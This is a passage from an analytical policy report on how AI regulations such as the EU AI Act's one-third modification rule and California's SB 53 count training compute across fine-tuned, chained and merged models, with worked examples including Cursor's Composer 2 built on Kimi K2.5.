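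If C has no duties, someone else may have to take them on. Law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the guidelines as implying that, below the one-third line, the original provider remains responsible for a modified model's compliance, even if it had nothing to do with the modification. There is an exception when the company that modified the model markets it under its own name or trademark. Companies usually sell under their own names, so the exception could cover most commercial cases. Outside the exception, it is troubling that A would be responsible for a model that C pushed over the threshold, perhaps without A's knowledge.

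I think the objection is a good reason not to give C the same duties as a company that trained the whole model. But it does not justify counting C's model as 1.0, because a regulator could learn almost nothing from that figure about what the model can do. How to divide the work between A, B and C is a separate question from how to count.

### When nobody knows the upstream compute

The practical objection worries me more. C can calculate its own compute from its chip records, but it can learn about the other 9.5 only from A and B. They may have kept no records, gone out of business or decided the figure is a trade secret.

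Estimation can fill some of the gap. When a provider notifies the European Commission, it has to report its compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how it estimated the figure, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. So a missing number alone doesn't justify reporting nothing. But the Commission justifies its 30% margin for estimates by the difficulty of calculating compute precisely, for instance before training is complete. A company in that situation is estimating its own work, and C is in a much worse position.

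In the chain, a 30% margin on the reported total of 10.5 means that the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.4 to 13.7. If A, B and C each know their own figure to within 30%, A's could be off by 2.1, B's by 0.75 and C's by 0.3, so about two thirds of the possible error comes from A. Better records at C would therefore barely improve the accuracy of the total. A 30% error could put the total on the wrong side of the threshold unless the reported figure is above about 14.3 or below about 7.7.

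C might try the formula 6 × P × D, taking P from the file and guessing D, the number of training tokens. Two of the European Commission's examples show how poor such a guess can be. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model took more compute because its developer used about 70 times as many tokens per parameter. Models larger than these may vary less, because there is only so much good text to train on, but a developer who sees only the parameters of a file still can't expect to come within 30%.

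Suppose C starts from a model with 70 billion parameters and has good reason to think that the original developer used between 10 and 20 trillion tokens. The original training then took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If C adds 2 × 10^24, its total lies between 6.2 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. Most of that range is below the threshold, so an honest developer could estimate its total at the midpoint and never notify anyone.

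The law needs a default for cases where compute can't be estimated. If unknown compute counted as zero, developers would have an incentive to build on undocumented models, and upstream developers would gain customers by not disclosing their compute. If it counted as 10^25 FLOP, a student who fine-tuned a small undocumented model would be treated as having a systemic-risk model. The Commission's one-third rule already sets a default for a related problem. If a downstream developer can neither know nor estimate the original model's compute, the rule uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not.

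This default gives developers a strong reason to ask how much compute the original model took. If it took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary threshold is about 2.7 × 10^24, but a developer that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it faces a threshold 80 times lower. The default only determines whether the developer is a provider. It gives no figure to put into the cumulative total, and the guidelines have no equivalent rule for that. One possibility is to use the highest estimate that the public evidence supports, which for the 70-billion-parameter model would be 1.04 × 10^25. Developers would then have an incentive to obtain better information, and the student with a small model would be safe, because no plausible number of tokens could bring one that small near 10^25.

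Records passed on with the weights would be better than any default. The AI Act already requires some paperwork along the supply chain, but the compute figure doesn't have to go to the developers who need it. According to the European Commission, the documentation that providers prepare for the authorities includes the compute used in training. The documentation for companies that build on the model covers its intended tasks, technical integration, inputs and outputs, and training data, but not compute. So A might give its figure to the AI Office on request without C ever seeing it.

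The gap is widest for open models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A's checkpoint, at 7 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the systemic-risk threshold, so it may come with no compute record. But a lineage rule depends most on the records of checkpoints like A's, because anyone can push them over the threshold with a modest amount of further training.

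A useful record would have to list individual jobs, not just a running total. For a simple chain, C could add its 1.0 to a figure of 9.5. But if C merged two models with a common ancestor, it would need to know which jobs they share to avoid counting them twice. Each entry could contain an identifier for the job, its compute, the method of estimation, the identifiers of the jobs that supplied its weights, and a fingerprint of the resulting file, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. C would add its own entry and pass the list on.

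Writing such an entry would take A very little work, since the Commission already expects providers in the EU to keep track of their compute. The entry could still be false, because a digital signature can prove that A wrote "7.0" but not that A used only 7.0. Anyone can also delete the list, and a company outside the EU that never offers its model there has no duty to write one. A regulator could compare entries with the records of the companies that rented out the chips, at least for large jobs. It couldn't do this for old checkpoints of unknown origin, so the default rule would still apply to them.

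### Tracing the whole causal history

Lineage accounting follows weights, but other things also pass from one training job to another. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a wider count that traces a computation's whole causal history. It includes any earlier computation that helped produce the final model, whether or not the model contains weights from that computation.

The table shows how each method treats particular kinds of compute. The EU column follows the Commission's guidelines, and the last column uses a literal reading of "whole causal history".

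| Compute used for | Lineage total | EU cumulative compute | Whole causal history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining by an earlier owner, whose weights the model keeps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |
| Training a model whose outputs the new model learned from | No | No | Yes |
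| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No | No | Yes |
| Research that contributed only lessons for the engineers | No | No | Yes |

Suppose B, in the chain above, also trained a reward model with 0.5 units of compute and used 0.4 units to generate private training data with another company's model, which had taken 20 units to train. C's lineage total remains 10.5. The EU figure rises to 10.9 because it counts the compute for generating the data but not for training the model that produced it. The causal total is 31.4, about three times the lineage total.

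The wider count is attractive because a developer can't lower it by changing how compute passes from one model to the next. Whether the developer copies weights, trains on another model's answers or uses another model as a judge, the earlier compute stays in the total. The count also fits the first premise of the argument for lineage accounting fairly well. If the 20 units spent on the other company's model improved B's model, it is hard to see why they should matter less than 20 units that reached it through the weights.

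It is hard to know where to stop counting. Web pages now contain a great deal of text that AI models wrote, so any developer that trains on recent web text inherits some of the compute behind those models, many of which learned from text by earlier models. If all of this compute counted, the totals for a small chatbot and a leading model would both include a large part of all the compute ever used for language models, and would no longer distinguish between them. The threshold would also have to be much higher, since 10^25 was not set with such totals in mind.

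Counting everything in a model's ancestry is workable only with a cut-off, such as counting only computation that a developer commissioned or knowingly used. The European Commission's list of exclusions is in effect a series of such cut-offs. It leaves out publicly available synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, a reason that concerns what the provider can establish rather than how the data affects capability. The same reasoning supports following weights, at least as a starting point, because a developer nearly always knows which file it started from but may not know which models wrote the web pages in its training data.

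## Counting only what each developer adds

Per-actor accounting starts from the one figure that a developer can take from its own records, which is the compute it added itself.

A legislator can write such a rule in a pure form or a relative form. In the pure form, the regulator compares a developer's added compute with a fixed number:

a > T

Here a is the compute that the developer itself used and T is the threshold. In the relative form, the regulator compares the added compute with the compute behind the model that the developer started from:

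a > r × o

Here o is the original model's training compute and r is a fixed fraction, which in the EU is one third.

The pure and relative forms can cover different developers. In the chain from the last section, A used 7.0, B added 2.5 and C added 1.0, in units of 10^24 FLOP. No developer's own compute reaches a fixed threshold of 10, although C's model took 10.5 in total. Under the one-third rule, B crosses the threshold because its 2.5 is 36% of the 7.0 it received, but C doesn't because its 1.0 is only 11% of 9.5. The pure form measures the size of a developer's own project, while the relative form roughly measures how much the developer changed the model.

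### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission drew on EU product law, under which a product may count as new if somebody overhauls it to change its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such changes are hard to measure in advance, the Commission's guidelines add an indicative criterion that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

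An earlier version of the guidelines considered only the compute a company added, regardless of how much the original model took. The European Commission (2025) consulted on the guidelines until 22 May 2025, including on the position of companies that modify models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the proposal at that stage presumed that a company was a provider if it used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model. One modern chip can do that much computation in about 80 days. Under the final rule, the threshold for modifying a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 900 times higher.

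The Commission's reason for a relative line follows from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. Further training normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so P cancels out:

a / o ≈ (6 × P × D_added) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_added / D_original

For ordinary training on text, the rule therefore compares amounts of data. Suppose developers trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on 15 trillion tokens each. A company that modifies either model becomes its provider once it trains the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the small model and 2.1 × 10^24 for the large one. Under a fixed compute threshold, the same dataset could make a company the provider of the large model but not of the small one.

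This equal treatment depends on the original developers having used similar amounts of data. If two models each have 10 billion parameters, but one was trained on 5 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion, the thresholds are about 1.7 trillion and 6.7 trillion tokens. A company that trains both on the same 3 trillion tokens of medical text becomes the provider of the first model only. This difference is defensible, because the second model has already seen more text and would probably change less.

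Reinforcement learning fits the reasoning less well, because the model generates much of its own training material. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and it is unclear whether this includes generating the attempts that the training program then scores. Suppose a company starts from a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate attempts and 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to update the weights. The compute it adds is 20% of the original if only the updates count and 50% if both count, so the answer determines whether the company is a provider.

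In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the figure of one third by expectation rather than calculation. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to authorities and to companies that build on it, and to use enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. As a rough estimate from the Chinchilla relationship, a third more compute would lower prediction error by about 4%, roughly twice the smallest improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos considered reliably detectable. But even if every modification above one third is significant, the large effects of modest fine-tuning suggest that some smaller ones are too.

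Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines explicitly apply the line only to companies other than the original provider. The Commission also suggests looking at who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the provider still holds the weights, so it may count as the one modifying the model.

### When the original figure is unknown

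A company that cannot know or estimate the original model's compute has to use the fallback described earlier, which is a third of the legal threshold for that model's class. The table compares this fallback with the cutoff that would apply if the company knew the original model's compute.

| Original model's actual compute (FLOP) | Line if the company knows the figure | Line if it doesn't | Known line divided by fallback |
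|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 |

For models that meet the usual compute criteria for their class, the fallback is the lowest value that the true line could have, so a company can't avoid being a provider by not knowing the figure. The drawback is that the fallback can be far below the true line, especially for models just under the systemic-risk threshold. For a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the line drops from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 when the figure is missing. An undocumented base model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a line 100 times higher, although it used only a third more compute.

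Suppose a company adds 10^23 FLOP of training to the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, which would take 100 chips a little under a month and increase the compute by about 1%. If the original developer published the model's training compute, the company has no provider duties. If the developer didn't publish it and the company can't estimate it, the company takes on a provider's duties for its modification.

Most companies could probably avoid the fallback by estimating the original model's training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model in the last section took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is between 1.4 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^24. That range is too wide for the Commission's 30% margin, but an addition of 10^23 FLOP is far below even its low end. A better fallback would be a third of the lowest plausible figure for the original model, which would still be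 cautious without treating a large model as a tiny one.

### Passing the threshold without becoming a provider

Even with perfect records, the one-third rule leaves a gap just above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company added compute equal to only 22% of the original, so it isn't normally a provider. The laboratory isn't over the threshold either, because another company's training isn't part of the lifecycle of the laboratory's model.

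The size of the gap follows from the two conditions. The added compute a must bring the total above 10^25 without exceeding a third of the original compute o:

10^25 − o < a ≤ o / 3

Both can hold only if o is more than 7.5 × 10^24. If o is between that figure and 10^25, one further developer can raise the total to as much as about 1.33 × 10^25 without anyone becoming the provider of a model above the threshold.

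A longer chain can go much further. In the table below, which gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute behind the model they receive.

| Company | Compute behind the model it receives | Compute it adds | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 2.7 | 11.7 |
| Second | 11.7 | 3.5 | 15.2 |
| Third | 15.2 | 4.6 | 19.8 |
| Fourth | 19.8 | 5.9 | 25.7 |

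The last model took about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than two and a half times the threshold. The four later companies did 65% of that training, but none added more than a third of the compute already used. Because the permitted addition grows with the total, eight companies each adding just under a third could multiply the original compute by almost ten.

Such chains would be expensive. The first company's share would occupy 1,000 modern chips for more than two months, and the fourth company's for almost five. Companies with a few thousand chips could do this, so the risk comes from them rather than from hobbyists.

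Whether every company in the chain stays below the line depends on which model is the "original model" after several modifications, and the guidelines don't explain this. The calculation above takes it to be the model that each company received. It could also be the first laboratory's model, since companies below the line never become providers of models of their own. The line would then stay at 3 × 10^24, and the second company would cross it with 3.5 × 10^24. But four companies that each added 2.9 × 10^24 would still bring the total to 2.1 × 10^25 without any of them crossing the line, because both readings count each company's modifications separately.

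The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could respond by deciding that a 22% modification changed the model significantly and treating the second company as a provider. The company could object that, under the Commission's General FAQ, modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third, which sounds like a firm rule. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It would have to find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

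Designation works best for models that have already attracted attention. The provider's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the designation, whereas a compute threshold can require notification before training starts. The Commission would also still have to decide who the provider of the combined model is. These powers make the gap less serious, but they depend on the Commission learning about the further training, which no company in the chain has a duty to report.

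### A frontier model without a frontier developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) counts compute once to decide whether a model is covered and again to decide whether its developer is. The two definitions are worded differently in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A "frontier model" is a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the Act, this total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That developer doesn't need to have done the original run. For a model with two developers, the total is therefore close to what lineage accounting would give.

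A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. The definition also requires that the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train that model be at least enough to meet the technical specifications in the definition of a frontier model. Because the subject of the verb is the person, the natural reading is that the developer itself must use more than 10^26 operations.

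Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continues training it with 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model. But if each company counts only the operations it added, neither is a frontier developer. The Act's main duties apply to frontier developers, so on this reading nobody has those duties for this model.

The personal reading is more likely, though no court appears to have ruled on it. The opposing argument is that the "technical specifications" might include the instruction to count the original run, in which case the second company could count the first company's 8 × 10^25 towards its own total. But then anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model for an afternoon would also become a frontier developer, and the condition about the person's own compute would have almost no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that leave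 part of a law without effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, also links the technical specifications to the 10^26 figure without mentioning inherited compute.

The definition of a model also has a gap when three companies train one in turn. Suppose they use 6 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Read literally, the definition counts the original run and the modifications by "the developer". If that is the third company, the count is 8 × 10^25, which leaves out the second company's work. A court might well read the phrase more broadly, but the drafters seem to have had two stages in mind.

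Some of this results from a deliberate choice. The legislature wrote in the Act's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it accepted that models from such companies may need further legislation later. Requiring the developer itself to use 10^26 operations protects thousands of people who adapt large models on small budgets, but it also means that identical weights can have different legal consequences. A large laboratory that already counts as a frontier developer because of another model would probably have to publish a report for the 1.3 × 10^26 model if it did the last 5 × 10^25 operations of training, while a newcomer that did the same would not.

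The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The department can't change them itself. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers were covered, but legislators replaced this power with the annual recommendations. Closing the gap would therefore take another bill.

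California's previous attempt, Senate Bill 1047, handled further training more explicitly. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have had duties of its own if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Because this rule applied only when the original model was already covered, it would not have caught the company that added 5 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^25.

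A federal export rule of January 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues describe it as controlling exports of the weights of models trained with more than that amount. The rule did not cover weights that anyone could already download. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

When the European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it thought few modifications might yet reach one third of the original model's training compute. Eight months later, Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, released a model that far exceeded that share.

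Composer 2 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages of further training. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code, to improve the model's knowledge of programming. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks, in which the model edited files, ran programs and received rewards for solutions that worked.

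On CursorBench, the company's test of software engineering, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Cursor built that test from its engineers' work and trained the model in the same software environment, so the gain is probably largest there. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 in Cursor's measurements. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on that test in Cursor's setup but 73.0 in Moonshot's. The further training greatly improved some skills and may have barely changed others.

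eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor did not confirm that Composer 2 used Kimi until users noticed references to it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. By that figure, the added compute was about three times the original, or nine times the EU's threshold of one-third of the original. Cursor would probably still be over the threshold even if the Commission left out most of the reinforcement learning compute because it generated attempts rather than updating weights. The countable compute would have to fall to about a ninth of the reported amount to drop below the threshold.

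According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the next version started from the same Kimi checkpoint, but it received more additional training. That training used 85% of the model's total compute, almost six times as much as the base, according to Cursor's *Composer* page.

These are shares, and the thresholds are in FLOP. A rough conversion is possible because a blog post by Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, so the formula should use the 32 billion active parameters rather than the full trillion:

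6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If this is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor used about 9 × 10^24. Both figures are probably too low, because K2.5 had further training after K2. The counting method still matters, because the lineage total is above 10^25 while Cursor's own compute might be just below it. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would be the model's provider under the EU's rule and would have to count the inherited compute, which would put the model over the systemic-risk threshold. The relative rule requires only Robinson's share for the first step, so it gives a clear answer even though the FLOP figures don't.

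Cursor's next model should be easier to classify. The company is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor has also told two congressional committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. If SpaceX and Cursor count as one developer, both ways of counting give the same total for a model they train from scratch.

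### Control, knowledge and public resources

Supporters of per-actor accounting can argue that duties should follow control and knowledge. A developer decides how much compute to add and can change its plans to stay under a legal threshold, but it had no influence over training that happened before it received the weights. If only its own compute counts, it can also tell before it begins whether it will be covered. California's Act requires the Department of Technology to consider this kind of advance certainty when it reviews the definitions, along with whether the rules are simple and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The pure form does well on all three criteria. For example, a company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute its customer used. The relative form does less well because a developer also has to know how much compute its predecessor used.

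Casper and colleagues make a different argument, which applies only to open resources. They would count the compute that a developer uses itself, buys or obtains through partnerships, but exempt the compute behind models and data that others provide for free. They favor the exemption because records of where open models come from are often too poor to support an accurate figure, and because open models already provide a "zero-effort floor" of capability for everyone. If anybody can download a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that adds 2 × 10^24 is responsible for the improvement but not for abilities that the public already had.

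The weakness of this argument is that the two contributions don't simply add up. In a small experiment, Cursor researchers gave three copies of another company's open model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then gave each a brief fine-tuning and an identical reinforcement learning run. The copies that predicted code better before the reinforcement learning also earned higher rewards after it. A rule that counts only the last stage would treat the three runs as equal, even though the same added compute produced different results depending on the earlier training. The experiment used only one modest model and three copies, but the result is what one would expect if later training builds on earlier knowledge.

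Pure per-actor accounting gives the same figure, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, to a developer that trains a model from scratch with that much compute and to one that adds that much to a downloaded model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. On the Chinchilla relationship, the second developer's model, with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, should have about 23% lower prediction error than the first's. The public already had access to the downloaded model, but not to the finished model that the company puts on the market.

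The floor also rises as developers publish larger models. With a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company that adds 9 × 10^24 stays below it whether its starting model took 3 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that modest further training can substantially change a highly capable model, and that regulators may want a separate rule for starting models already above the threshold, as Senate Bill 1047 had. They also suggest counting the compute of an open model that the same developer released recently, for example within the previous six months. Under that exception, a company that publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds another 4 × 10^24 three months later would have to count 1.2 × 10^25.

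The public-resource argument doesn't cover a checkpoint that is transferred privately, because nobody else could use it. In the earlier example of a half-trained model being sold, the start-up and the buyer each use 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would have the buyer count what it bought, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25. The total is the same under the EU's rule, because the buyer doubles the original compute and so becomes the provider. The buyer's count stays at 7 × 10^24 only under the pure form, which makes no adjustment for purchases.

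Real transactions can be harder to classify. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which suggests that they are a free resource. But Moonshot also said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). If the weights were a free resource, Cursor's count for Composer 2 is about 9 × 10^24 on the rough estimate above. If the partnership means that Cursor paid for them, the count is about 1.2 × 10^25.

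## Counting compute in merged and averaged models

A model produced by continued training has one line of ancestors, so a regulator can add up its compute by working backwards. A merged model has two or more parents, which often share part of their training, and merging them takes almost no compute. Averaging three models with 100 billion parameters each takes less than 10^12 operations, which a modern chip can do in less than a millisecond. A company that only merges other people's models therefore has almost no compute of its own to report. Under lineage accounting, a regulator has to decide how to combine the parents' figures.

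### How merging works

The simplest method is plain averaging. Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, write it as a weighted sum of the models' parameters:

θ_merged = α_1 × θ_1 + α_2 × θ_2 + … + α_N × θ_N

Here θ_i is the full list of weights in model i, and the α's are shares that add to 1. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in another, equal shares give 0.40, and shares of a quarter and three quarters give 0.45. The models must have the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart in the others. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues called such averages "model soups" and found that averaging several fine-tuned image models improved accuracy without making the result slower to run.

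Another method works with differences from a common base. For each fine-tuned model, the developer subtracts the base model's weights, which leaves a list of changes called a task vector. The developer then adds the changes from several models back to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ × [(θ_1 − θ_base) + (θ_2 − θ_base) + …]

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a model trained on law and 0.48 in one trained on medicine, the changes are +0.06 and −0.02. Adding them in full (λ = 1) gives 0.54. Averaging them (λ = 1/2) gives 0.52, the same as the plain average of the two trained models. Working with differences lets the developer choose how strongly to apply the changes and resolve conflicts between them, for example by discarding small changes or those in opposite directions.

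A developer can also join models without averaging most of their weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them process each token. Different people can train the experts separately and then place them side by side in one model, which is larger than any of the models it was made from.

### Why merged models usually share an ancestor

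Averaging usually fails when the parents began training from different random weights. The hidden units of a neural network have no fixed order. A developer can swap two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, and the network will give exactly the same answers. Suppose unit 1 in one network responds to French text and unit 2 responds to computer code, and the reverse is true in another network. Averaging the networks gives two units that each respond weakly to both. Real layers have thousands of units, and two separate runs will almost never arrange them in the same order.

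Researchers measure the damage by the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss (prediction error) along the straight line between two models exceeds the loss expected from the models at its ends. If two models each have a loss of 2.0 and their average has a loss of 6.0, the barrier is at least 4.0. Two models merge well when the barrier is close to zero.

Reordering one model's units to match the other's can reduce the barrier. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025), researchers trained two image classifiers from different random starts and realigned one in this way. They cite a conjecture that two such models, trained on the same task, are equivalent apart from the order of their units. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, start from an earlier finding that sufficiently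 wide networks can merge without reordering, once the scale of their outputs is corrected. To merge narrower networks too, they looked for orderings that stop the two networks interfering with each other, then added the weights instead of averaging them. This worked even when one network classified handwritten digits and the other classified clothing. But these are small image models, and the results don't show that two large language models from unrelated pretraining runs could be merged in the same way.

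Models that descend from the same checkpoint mostly avoid the problem because they inherit the same order of units. Most practical merges therefore have a shared ancestor, and a regulator who adds the parents' compute totals will usually count the shared training twice.

Averaging can fail even when the models share an ancestor. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) trained separate versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The average of all the versions scored 6.5 across seven categories of test when the mathematics and code versions had received further pretraining on specialised data, and 36.9 when they had not. The original model scored 31.3. Averaging is less likely to work the more training each branch receives on its own.

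### Three ways to combine the parents' compute

A regulator could add up the parents' totals, take the total of the largest parent, or count every distinct training job once. The lineage total uses the last of these rules. For two parents, A and B, it is:

T(merged) = T(A) + T(B) − T(shared) + c(merge)

T(shared) is the compute of all the jobs that both parents descend from, and c(merge) is the compute of the merge itself. With three or more parents, it is easier to list all the jobs and delete the duplicates.

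Suppose a base model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One developer trains a copy for another 1 × 10^24 FLOP, a second developer trains a separate copy for another 2 × 10^24, and someone merges the two. Adding the parents' totals of 7 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 gives 1.5 × 10^25, which counts the base model's training twice. Counting each training run once gives 9 × 10^24. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, so whether the presumption covers the merged model depends only on the counting rule.

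The table includes this case and three others, all with invented figures in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Case | Sum of parents' totals | Largest parent | Distinct jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base of 6 forks, the branches add 1 and 2, and someone merges them | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| Someone averages that merged model with the parent of 8 | 23 | 8 | 9 |
| A developer combines three unrelated models of 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
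| A developer averages 16 fine-tuned versions of a base of 8, each of which added 0.05 | 128.8 | 8.05 | 8.8 |

Adding the parents' totals overstates compute when models are closely related. In the second case, the total rises from 15 to 23 without new training, and anyone could raise it again by repeating the merge. In the last case, the sum exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although the developer used only 8.8 × 10^24.

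The problem is even clearer when averaging is frequent. In the earlier DiLoCo example, four workers used 3 × 10^24 FLOP each and averaged their weights 200 times. Treating each round of averaging as a merge and adding the parents' totals would push the count past 10^25 FLOP in the fifth round, when the workers had together used only about 3 × 10^23.

Taking the largest parent avoids double counting and needs little paperwork, because the merging company only has to know one total. But it would count the finished DiLoCo run as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute that went into the final weights. Averaging separately trained models once at the end is the extreme case of the same technique, so it is hard to justify a rule that gives the right answer for 200 rounds of averaging and a quarter of that answer for one round. Counting distinct jobs gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases.

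In the third case, three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP have no shared ancestor. Counting distinct jobs gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the sum of the parents' totals, so the combined model is over the EU threshold although the merge itself used almost no compute. The distinct-job rule is least convincing as a measure of capability in this case. Under the Chinchilla relationship, a model from a single well-planned run with three times the compute would have about 15% lower prediction error than any one of the three models, but a merge is not guaranteed to achieve this. Simply averaging three language models from different random starts may produce a useless model that still counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

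Counting each parent's compute in proportion to its share in the average can give a total that is too low. In the forked example, equal shares would give half of 7 × 10^24 plus half of 8 × 10^24, or 7.5 × 10^24, which is less than the larger parent had before the merge. A small share also doesn't necessarily mean that a model had little influence. One of the best merges that Khalifa and colleagues found gave a weight of 0.09 to a checkpoint that had scored zero on one of the two tasks they were optimising.

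### How much capability merging adds

Khalifa and colleagues took 16 checkpoints of a 104-billion-parameter model from separate fine-tuning runs at one company. The runs differed in data, objectives and settings, so some checkpoints were better at code and others at following instructions. A search program tried 50 combinations of shares, scored each merged model on a pair of tasks and used the scores to choose the next combination. The table shows the average score on each pair.

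| Pair of tasks | Best single checkpoint | Equal average of all 16 | Best merge found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instruction following | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Code and multistep reasoning | 40.5 | 42.7 | 44.4 |
| Broad knowledge and instruction following | 50.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |

The best merges gained two to four points over the best single checkpoint and did not do noticeably worse on tasks outside the search. This is useful to a developer that already has the checkpoints, but it is a small gain for 16 training runs. The models were also closely related, so a regulator can infer little from the result about combining models from separate pretraining runs.

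Khalifa and colleagues put the search at about 10% of the compute needed to fine-tune one model, most of which presumably went on testing the candidates. The European Commission lets providers leave purely diagnostic evaluations out of the count, but these evaluations determined the final weights. They resemble the synthetic examples that a provider generates and rejects, which do count, so a careful provider would probably include them.

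Meta uses merging for its Llama models. Erben and colleagues say that merging parallel training branches is standard practice at some providers, citing the Llama 3 technical report. Khalifa and colleagues note that the report mentions averaging models trained with different settings and data mixtures but gives no further details, so the gain from averaging is unknown.

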